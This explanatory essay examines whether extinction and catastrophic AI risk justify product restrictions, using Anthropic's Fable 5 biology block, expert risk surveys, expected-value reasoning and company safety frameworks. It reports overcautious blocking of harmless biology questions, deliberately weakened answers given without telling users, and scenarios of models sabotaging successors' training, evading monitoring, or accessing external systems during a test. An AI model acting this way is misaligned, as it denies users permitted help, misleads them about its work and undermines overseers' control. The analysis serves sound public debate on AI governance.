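# Whether extinction risk should shape AI products: how safety-focused companies justify their policies and what critics say

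## Extinction risk, product decisions and the companies involved

Several artificial intelligence (AI) companies say that the technology could kill millions of people or even end humanity, and some give that danger as a reason for decisions about their products. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, released Claude Fable 5, its most capable publicly available model at the time. When a student asked Fable 5 a school biology question, an older, weaker model would usually answer instead, with a notice of the switch. Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, knowing that this would frustrate people with honest reasons for asking, because misuse in such a field "could potentially be catastrophic".

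Anthropic accepted that some harmless questions, such as homework about cell division, would go unanswered in order to guard against the rare user who intended harm. Whether that was sensible depends on how large and how likely the danger is, and whether blocking questions does much to reduce it. The answer also depends on terms that companies, lawmakers and critics use in different senses.

### Extinction, catastrophe and ordinary harm

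Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. In 2022, the US Congress defined the more general term "existential risk" in law. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines it as the potential for an outcome that results in human extinction, and uses a separate term, "global catastrophic risk", for events that would seriously harm or set back civilization worldwide. Surveys about AI often group extinction with a permanent loss of human control over the future, which some people might survive.

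Catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm short of extinction. California's legislature placed the lower edge of that range far below anything global in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier models, meaning the most capable AI models of their time. Under the statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of the following:

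- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Lawmakers left out harm from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere.

Companies use more than one of these scales. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing dangerous capabilities, uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, recommends a definition in line with California's. By the same phrase, Anthropic can therefore mean 51 deaths or human extinction, depending on the document. The *Frontier Governance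 Framework* from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion and notes that the company's older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) may define catastrophic risk differently.

Ordinary product harm is smaller and much more familiar than extinction. If a chatbot tells a patient the wrong dose of a medicine, the error may be serious for that patient, but such errors happen often enough for a company to count them, correct the model and pay compensation. Releasing a product and fixing it afterwards can be a reasonable policy for this kind of harm.

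Correcting problems only after they cause harm is a poor policy for an engineered outbreak that kills thousands, because the correction would come too late and there would be no series of earlier cases to learn from. This is the usual argument for testing AI models before release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes it in *Policy on the AI Exponential* by comparing AI to aircraft. He wants qualified third parties to test the most powerful models and the US government to have the power to block any that fail.

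Nobody would be left to correct mistakes after extinction, and one careful company could not prevent it if a careless one built the fatal system. Amodei accepts that the aircraft comparison may stop working. He writes that governments may need more aggressive measures if AI systems come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials". Others want governments to take such measures now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban AI training above a fixed amount of computing power. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for a halt. A topic filter on one company's chatbot is a small measure compared with such a treaty.

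### Three routes to disaster

*Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science*, distinguishes between large-scale social harms, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control. AI companies concentrate on malicious use and loss of control, and are also concerned that AI will speed up AI research.

In the misuse route, a person who intends harm gets the necessary skill from a model. Anthropic distinguishes two levels of biological and chemical danger. At the lower level, a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science education obtain and use a known type of weapon. At the higher level, it could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, helping the team create new weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. For cyberattacks, the other main form of misuse,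 Amodei describes disruption to finance, critical infrastructure and national security but gives no death toll.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. The early stage that concerns Anthropic would happen largely inside AI companies. A model that staff rely on heavily could interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. Anthropic worries that this sabotage, even if it killed no one at the time, would raise the odds of a later global catastrophe and that nobody could undo it.

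Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building better AI systems, could add to extinction risk indirectly, by speeding up progress and bringing on the other dangers before safeguards are ready. Anthropic treats its threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling is a demanding standard. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. A year at double speed contains two such years of progress, so the gain is 9 × 9 = 81.

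Not all of these routes lead to extinction. Warnings about biological misuse usually stop at mass casualties. Amodei writes of weapons that "could threaten millions", and a January 2026 essay of his, as reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, contains a similar figure. He describes a threat to "humanity itself" only in extreme cases of autonomous misbehavior. Scher and colleagues make the same distinction, although they want much stronger measures. They think humanity could probably survive misuse, war and economic upheaval, but that AI systems able to disempower people permanently would plausibly cause extinction. The systems might do so deliberately, to stop humans from building rivals, or as a side effect of pursuing goals unrelated to human survival.

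A team at the research organization RAND approached the question from the skeptical side. Its hypothesis was that no scenario could be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, recounts the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change:

- Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in existence.
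- A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to total lethality, but AI would still have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves.
- Ordinary global warming would not be enough. A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable, if AI could arrange their manufacture in secret.

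Vermeer adds that AI would need four things to succeed: the objective of causing extinction, control of the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating after society had collapsed. *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI should limit itself to those three methods. The objection is fair and weakens any reassurance drawn from the study, but it does little to show that people misusing AI could cause extinction. A terrorist with a chatbot lacks most of what Vermeer lists, above all the means to keep killing after society has collapsed. An AI system already beyond human control would be a more plausible cause of a pandemic that killed everyone.

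Fable 5's biology block guards against human misuse, so the most direct argument for it is that misuse could cause mass casualties. Evidence that extinction is very unlikely would not by itself show that the block was a mistake, and a company that defended the block by citing extinction would need several more steps in its argument.

### The decisions at stake

A product decision is a company's choice about what to sell and to whom. Seven kinds come up repeatedly in the disputes of 2025 and 2026. Fable 5 and its sister models provide examples of the first six.

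- Release: Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class.
- Delay: In April 2026 Anthropic had released an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. The general public had to wait while the company developed stronger safeguards.
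- Restricted access: Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and only approved organizations can use it. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its cyber-capable models, as Axios reported.
- Blocked topics: Fable 5 launched with safety classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for restricted subjects. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. A flagged request went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, a handover that Anthropic calls a fallback. By the company's count fewer than 5% of sessions involved one.
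- Weakened answers: At launch Fable 5 also gave deliberately less effective help with building frontier language models, and it did not tell the user. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026), a blogger, quoted the company's reason from the system card, the document that reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards: recent models could accelerate their own development.
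- Data retention: Anthropic began to keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*, this set aside earlier contracts under which the company kept nothing. By September it was introducing safeguards for business customers that, it told Axios, in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), could protect them as well as zero retention would.
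- Pace of development: In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. An unreleased model had accessed external systems during an internal cyber test, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported.

These policies burden different people. Blocking a topic hinders a biology teacher, retaining data is a problem for a corporate customer with confidential files, and pausing training sets back the company itself.

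### The companies and the 2023 statement

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the best-known public commitment on the subject, says in one sentence that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. The center, a nonprofit, announced it on May 30, 2023. Signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the chief executives of three leading AI companies: Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, also signed, as did Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI and later moved to Microsoft. No leader of Meta, the owner of Facebook, had signed when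 the center issued the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

The sentence contains no probability, date or policy. A signatory could keep building and selling AI without contradicting it, and most of the company leaders did.

The five companies differ in how openly they connect the danger to what they sell. Anthropic does so most openly, giving catastrophe as the reason for particular restrictions in its product announcements, though it discusses the threat to humanity as a whole mainly in Amodei's essays and its policy documents. OpenAI's leaders have used language at least as strong. Scher and colleagues quote Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, however, uses the drier phrase "severe harm" and tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement.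 More recently, OpenAI has called for global standards on when development should slow or stop. Senior people at Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but it does not link that risk to any product. Meta's leaders did not sign it.

### Three criticisms

One objection is that the warnings benefit the companies that issue them. Calling a model too dangerous for general sale also implies that it is very powerful. Strict rules may burden smaller rivals more than large firms, and refusing to help people build competing models protects market share whatever the motive. TechCentral.ie pointed out that Anthropic was calling for a coordinated global slowdown while preparing for a possible stock market listing. Amodei has himself named AI companies as a source of risk, and Axios quotes him on the "literally trillions of dollars per year" that tempt people in the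 industry to stay silent about the dangers. That money would give them a reason to play risks down, so self-interest does not explain every warning equally well.

Other critics attack the science. Estimates of the chance of extinction are judgments about events without precedent, and Vermeer, in Scientific American, doubts that they are very useful for policy. The biological claims are narrower and easier to test, but they still depend on uplift, the extra help that a model gives an attacker compared with what the attacker could get elsewhere. Uplift is difficult to measure, and if it is small, refusing to answer the teacher and the student adds little safety.

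The remaining critics judge the companies by their own warnings. They argue that people who really believed their work might kill everyone would do far more than filter some questions, and might stop the work altogether. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported the resignation while lawyers were working on share offerings for both Anthropic and OpenAI. These critics want many more restrictions, while critics of the science generally want fewer, so evidence that strengthens one case will often weaken the other.

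## The argument from extinction risk to a product restriction

A company that blocks questions on a subject because AI might kill enormous numbers of people relies on six premises:

1. AI could cause the harm.
2. The harm is likely enough to matter.
3. This product makes it more likely.
4. The restriction makes it less likely.
5. The reduction in risk is worth more than what users lose.
6. The company is entitled to make the choice.

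The argument fails if any of these claims is false. It also fails if the claims refer to different harms, as they would if a company cited extinction through uncontrolled AI to defend a filter against human misuse.

### Whether the harm is possible

The risk of mass-casualty misuse is hard to dismiss because people have killed with biological and chemical weapons without AI. The risk of extinction is more contested. The usual scenario begins with AI systems improving themselves until nobody can control them. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) compared that scenario with the evidence up to November 2025. He found no AI system that had sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness of its own, or lethal goals that developers could not correct. He also saw falling returns on research spending. Annual spending had grown from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion in five years,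 while the yearly gain on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

The MMLU figures prove little, because no model can score above 100% and gains must shrink as scores approach it. The absence of runaway improvement in earlier, weaker systems is also poor evidence about today's stronger ones. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) wrote that the idea had been abstract and futuristic until recently, but that current models' abilities made it seem plausible. He added that nobody has a clear framework for thinking about where it would lead.

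*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates three claims that people often conflate: AI can help with AI research, better AI can make that help more valuable, and the process can become autonomous enough to sustain itself. There is good evidence for the first claim, but it does not establish the other two. A model that writes code in an hour instead of a week may barely shorten the development cycle if other steps take most of the time.

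The first premise stands mainly because it claims only that uncontrolled AI could cause extinction, and nobody has shown that to be impossible. A company needs much more than that possibility to justify restricting a product.

### How likely researchers and company leaders think it is

The most cited evidence on probability comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 they invited about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. Respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person received one of three versions at random: a basic version with no time limit, one that specified human inability to control AI as the cause, and one that asked about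 the next 100 years.

The median answer was 5% for the basic version, 10% for the version about control and 5% for the version about the next 100 years. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. Extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the wording evidently affected the numbers.

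Asked to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, 68% of the same researchers thought good results more likely than bad ones. But 73% thought that AI letting dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. That finding is more relevant to the case for a biology block than the extinction figures are. However, it doesn't show how likely the researchers thought such misuse was, since people can worry about an unlikely scenario if it would be terrible.

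Only 15% of those invited took the survey, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Self-selection can have a large effect. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate on a similar question was in the 40–60% band, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace, who leads the survey, gives good reasons to think this problem was much smaller in her sample. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", participants were paid, and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The median was also 5% among those who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

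Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the framing of the questions and the survey's links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace concedes that the question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to extinction. Some written comments suggest that the share may be low. The claim that "researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction" therefore overstates the result.

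A later round in 2024 produced slightly higher figures. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that over half of its 1,580 respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. Researchers may also have become more willing to slow AI development. In 2023, 35% told Grace and her colleagues that slower progress would make them more optimistic, while 39% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half favored slowing or stopping frontier development, although the two surveys are not directly comparable.

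Other groups give different numbers, partly because they answer different questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. Its newer expert panel answered questions in May and June 2026 about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, as described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also includes the average forecast on Metaculus, a public prediction website.

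| Who gave the estimate | Event | Estimate (median unless noted) |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no time limit | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction caused by AI by 2100 | about 3% (mean) |
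| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |

Company leaders tend to give higher figures. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates of around 20% from Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, and 10–25% from Amodei. Amodei's figure includes catastrophes that people might survive. Scher and colleagues quote him on the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) reports a more specific estimate from one of his employees, which concerns human extinction within the next decade. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, gave no number but now sees "meaningful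 risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

Expert estimates of the risk vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of doom at 99.99%. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives the estimate of Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, as less than 0.01%. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. This might explain some of the low estimates. Hinton, whose own figure is 10–20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is "just giving you their gut feeling".

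### Whether the estimates are reliable enough to use

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, take Hinton's remark to its conclusion. They see only three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. The first is to count similar past cases, as an insurer does with drivers' accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction, and neither the loss of animal species nor the industrial revolution is a useful guide to losing control of a superintelligent machine. The second is to calculate it from a model, as astronomers do when they use a physical model and data on thousands of small impacts to work out how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but nobody has an equivalent model for AI.

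Estimates of extinction risk have to rely on personal judgment, and they vary widely. Even after participants in the 2022 tournament had spent months trying to persuade one another, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times smaller.

A forecaster's good record on other questions does not show that their estimate of extinction risk is reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never states a figure below 1%, and who would therefore overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Detecting this error with 95% confidence using a standard scoring method would take roughly a hundred million forecasts. They also suspect that estimates of extinction risk are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI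 researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it.

Grace does not claim that her respondents are reliable forecasters. She argues that guessing is unavoidable, because a government relies on a guess whether it restrains a technology or lets it proceed. She prefers the stated guesses of many informed people to the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. The survey also disproves the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. Her reply is sound as far as it goes, since estimates too poor to show that a restriction is needed can't show that it is unnecessary either.

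Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Better defenses against natural pandemics would qualify, but a block on homework about cell division would not, because it would do only harm if the risk were negligible.

However, they question the use of these probabilities only in public policy, where a government must justify limits on people's freedom to those who disagree. They accept that forecasts may be useful to companies and other private decision-makers. Their main argument therefore doesn't apply to a company that restricts its own product based on a guess, but it does apply when the company asks lawmakers to impose the same restriction on everyone.

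The two also argue more broadly that AI is a normal technology. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades because businesses, schools and governments were slow to change. If AI spreads as slowly, people will have time to adapt, and defenses outside the model can provide much of the protection. This is a reasonable answer to predictions of sudden mass unemployment. It is a weaker answer to concerns about misuse, because an attacker needs access to only one model and need not wait for hospitals or banks to adopt it. Loss of control could also begin inside AI companies, which adopt their own models first.

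### Whether the product adds to the danger

A danger can be real without a particular product making it worse. For biological misuse, the question is how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm, known as uplift, which researchers can study by comparing people who have a model with people who do not.

The link between a product and extinction is much less direct. Axios noted that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. A model on sale today could still add to the danger because its revenue pays for the next model, its programming skill speeds up research, and its success pushes rivals to hurry. A biology filter affects none of these. Limits on help with AI research address the danger more directly, and decisions about what to train and how fast address it more directly still.

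The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives some support to this emphasis on speed. In the table above, the panel rates a catastrophe by 2100 as five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that this was because society would have less time to adapt. The median expert put the chance of a smaller disaster by 2050, one causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, at 62%. The causes the panel mentioned most often were AI errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems, with deliberate weaponization by people further down. A company that based its restrictions on this list would give biology a lower priority, but the list ranks causes by likelihood, and an engineered pandemic could kill many more people than a failed power grid.

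### What one company's restriction achieves

A product's marginal risk is the risk it adds, given everything else that people can use. If a company blocks a dangerous question and a competitor answers it, the attacker loses only a few minutes. A dangerous product can therefore have a low marginal risk if equally capable models are easy to get. Axios points out that Chinese and other American companies are building powerful models, some of them free and open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Once someone has downloaded a model, its maker cannot add a filter to that copy.

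A restriction does less good and less harm when a rival's model is equally capable, because the honest biologist can switch to it as easily as the attacker can. The block then achieves little apart from inconvenience. Both the benefits and the harms are greatest while the company's model is clearly the best available, and that lead may be short. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Six months could still be valuable if governments or vaccine makers used the time well.

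Every company can also use the excuse that "someone else would do it anyway", and if they all do, nobody restricts anything. *Pacing the Frontier* describes companies and countries as under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support international tools for slowing down together. Conitzer uses game theory to analyze a similar problem, in which two parties each choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. The sensible choice for one company depends on what it expects the other to do, so a restriction that achieves little alone may achieve a great deal as part of an agreement.

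Amodei believes that one company can change what the others do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he argues that the risk of disaster depends on what developers do, and he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He writes that whether a model can help build a biological weapon depends on its safeguards, and whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it and whether they are willing to hold it back. He also thinks good practices spread through what he calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. On this view, a restriction could do more good by being imitated than it does directly.

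Amodei is surely right that the risk depends on what people do. This makes any single probability of doom, including his own, harder to interpret, because it depends on a forecast of how companies and governments will behave. His point also supports the idea that some restrictions can lower the risk, but it does not show that any particular one does. The evidence for imitation is mostly his own account of conversations with recruits. He also acknowledges that leading the field gives a company more influence but speeds the field up.

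### Whether the reduction in risk outweighs what users lose

The standard way to compare a small chance of disaster with a more certain cost is to calculate expected lives:

**expected lives saved = reduction in probability × lives at stake**

If an attack would kill 10 million people, a restriction that lowers its probability by 1 in 100,000 saves 10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100 lives in expectation. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so lowering its probability by 1 in a billion saves about 8 lives in expectation. These numbers are illustrative, and the expected savings are averages over many imagined cases, in almost all of which the restriction would save nobody.

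The cost can also include deaths. Imagine a new treatment that will save 10,000 lives a year. If the restriction delays it by one day, about 27 people die who would otherwise have lived (10,000 ÷ 365). The comparison then depends heavily on the probability:

| Disaster | Reduction in probability | Expected lives saved | Balance after 27 deaths from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack killing 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 73 saved |
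| Attack killing 10 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 17 lost |
| Extinction | 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 19 lost |
| Extinction | 1 in 100 million | 80 | 53 saved |

A tenfold change in the probability reverses the answer for both disasters, and nobody can measure these probabilities to within a factor of ten. The reduction of 1 in 100,000 might come from multiplying three guesses: a 1 in 100 chance that a capable group tries such an attack with the model, a 1 in 100 chance that the model's help makes the difference, and a 1 in 10 chance that the restriction stops them. If each guess is a little more than double the true value, the result is ten times too high. Competition alone could have the same effect. If nine out of ten attackers would get equivalent help from another model, the expected saving falls from 100 lives to 10.

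The harm from blocking questions is just as uncertain. A week's delay to the imaginary treatment would lead to about 190 deaths, enough to outweigh even the more favorable estimate for the attack. Many blocked questions would not delay any treatment, because the person asking is a student or can get the answer elsewhere. But a company that expects a lot from AI in medicine has to take the possible delays seriously. Amodei, who started out as a biologist, writes that he went into AI because he came to believe it would be the most effective way to speed up the search for treatments. If he is right, keeping the best model away from biologists does serious harm by slowing that search.

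A company can avoid some of the false precision by working out how much a restriction would have to reduce the probability of an attack to be justified, instead of estimating that probability. If the delay causes 27 deaths and the attack would kill 10 million people, the required reduction is about 1 in 365,000. People can then argue about whether the actual reduction is plausibly larger. *The Economics of p(doom)* addresses a similar question for the whole economy: what is the highest chance of doom that a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth?

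Extinction creates another problem for the method. The figure of 8 billion counts only people alive now. Someone who also counts the generations who would never be born can get a number so large that almost any reduction in the probability of extinction outweighs almost any drawback. By that reasoning, a company should block biology, chemistry and probably the rest of the product. The same reasoning could equally justify releasing everything, because AI might prevent extinction from some other cause. With stakes this large, the result depends almost entirely on guesses about very small probabilities.

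### Acting without a reliable probability

Under a precautionary approach, anyone who wants to pursue an activity that might cause an irreversible disaster must first show that it is safe, whatever its expected benefits. Scher and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue for halting the development of superintelligence. They call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict measures against accidents hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. Tens of thousands of people signed a 2025 statement that also requires evidence of safety first. It calls for a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence can be built safely and strong public support for building it.

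A simple rule of precaution is clearly attractive when the probability of extinction is unknown and a mistake would be final, but restrictions carry risks too. Scher and colleagues list several for their own proposal: people would forgo useful AI, some governments might find it easier to become authoritarian, the United States would give up its technological lead, and inspections could leak secrets. They think racing ahead is worse, but reaching that conclusion requires comparing risks, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

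The same problem arises on a small scale. Anthropic cannot rule out that Fable 5 would help someone start a pandemic, or that a blocked researcher would have used it to stop one. A rule against any choice that could lead to catastrophe would therefore forbid both answering and blocking the relevant questions.

Precaution is more useful as a narrower rule that companies should prefer the mistake that is easier to undo when the probabilities are unclear. This supports temporarily restricting a new model while its maker tests it, since the company can lift the block next month but cannot recall a pathogen. It gives less support to a block that stays in place without further testing, because the harm from the block accumulates and the company learns nothing that would help it decide when to lift it. That harm can also be irreversible, as when patients die waiting for a treatment.

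### Whether the company may decide

A business can normally decline to sell something, and it can refuse to help with a danger without proving that the danger is likely. That is enough to support a modest version of the final premise. The company's position is weaker if it hides the restriction, because customers then pay for something they are not getting and don't know to take their work elsewhere. It is also weaker if only a few companies offer models of comparable ability, since one company's refusal can then delay work across a whole field. Most of the people who would benefit from a delayed treatment are not Anthropic's customers, so they cannot respond by cancelling a contract.

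The main alternative is for governments to decide. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, two days after their survey closed, the US government used its export controls to order the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order did not count toward the forecast because the models had already been released. Some of the forecasters who expected early government action had cited Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as a sign that models had become dangerous. If officials reason the same way, one company's decision to withhold a model becomes part of the case for restricting every company, and outsiders then need to see the tests behind that decision.

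## How company safety frameworks decide what is released, and who checks them

AI companies make many of their release decisions under a safety framework, a set of published rules that link a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs before use or release. Anthropic issued its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and the current one, version 3.4, in July 2026. OpenAI has two frameworks. It calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The newer Frontier Governance Framework applies parts of that approach to legal duties in California and the European Union. Each company writes its own rules, runs most of the tests and judges the results, so it matters a great deal whether outsiders can check its work.

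### From a dangerous ability to a release decision

A company begins by naming the abilities that could lead to disaster. Anthropic lists four: helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, helping well-funded teams create new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and automated research. OpenAI covers cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation of the public, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Within the last group, it prioritizes testing for biological threats, which it considers potentially more severe. It notes that anyone building a nuclear weapon would still need fissile material and specialized equipment.

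The company then sets a threshold, a description of what a model would have to be able to do before it needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI's legal framework has three tiers for most dangers. The lowest describes modest help or limited independence, and the upper two are more serious:

| Danger | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful weaknesses | Finds and exploits unknown weaknesses in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal |
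| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives a novice with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process itself with laboratory equipment |
| Loss of control | Matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection in a variety of tests | Outperforms the best humans on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect it evading control |

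Both companies measure some of this help against a fixed baseline. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools of 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic sets its threshold against a world with no AI models better than those of 2023. If a company compared each model with the best one already on sale, every release would seem to add only a little, and the industry could arrive at a very dangerous model in small steps without any company crossing a threshold. But with a fixed baseline, a company may have to restrict a model even though a rival already offers the same help.

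To check whether a model has a dangerous ability, OpenAI starts with automated tests on tasks that stand in for it. It also considers attempts by human experts to get harmful help from the model, advice from specialists and more expensive tests by outsiders. It treats the results as a lower bound on the model's ability, because better tools and techniques may later bring out more. Anthropic gave up prespecified tests in October 2024 because it said they could miss new risks or be too cautious. It began to require a reasoned case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

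That case has become harder to make. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists on the company's latest risk assessment, describes how the company's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated by August. Models scored too close to the maximum for the results to be informative.

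A model that crosses a threshold needs matching safeguards. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises classifiers, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers, rewards for people who find ways around the classifiers, and security against theft of the model. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. Required safeguards can still fail. According to the same commentary, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, and it revised its view of past chemical and biological risk as a result.

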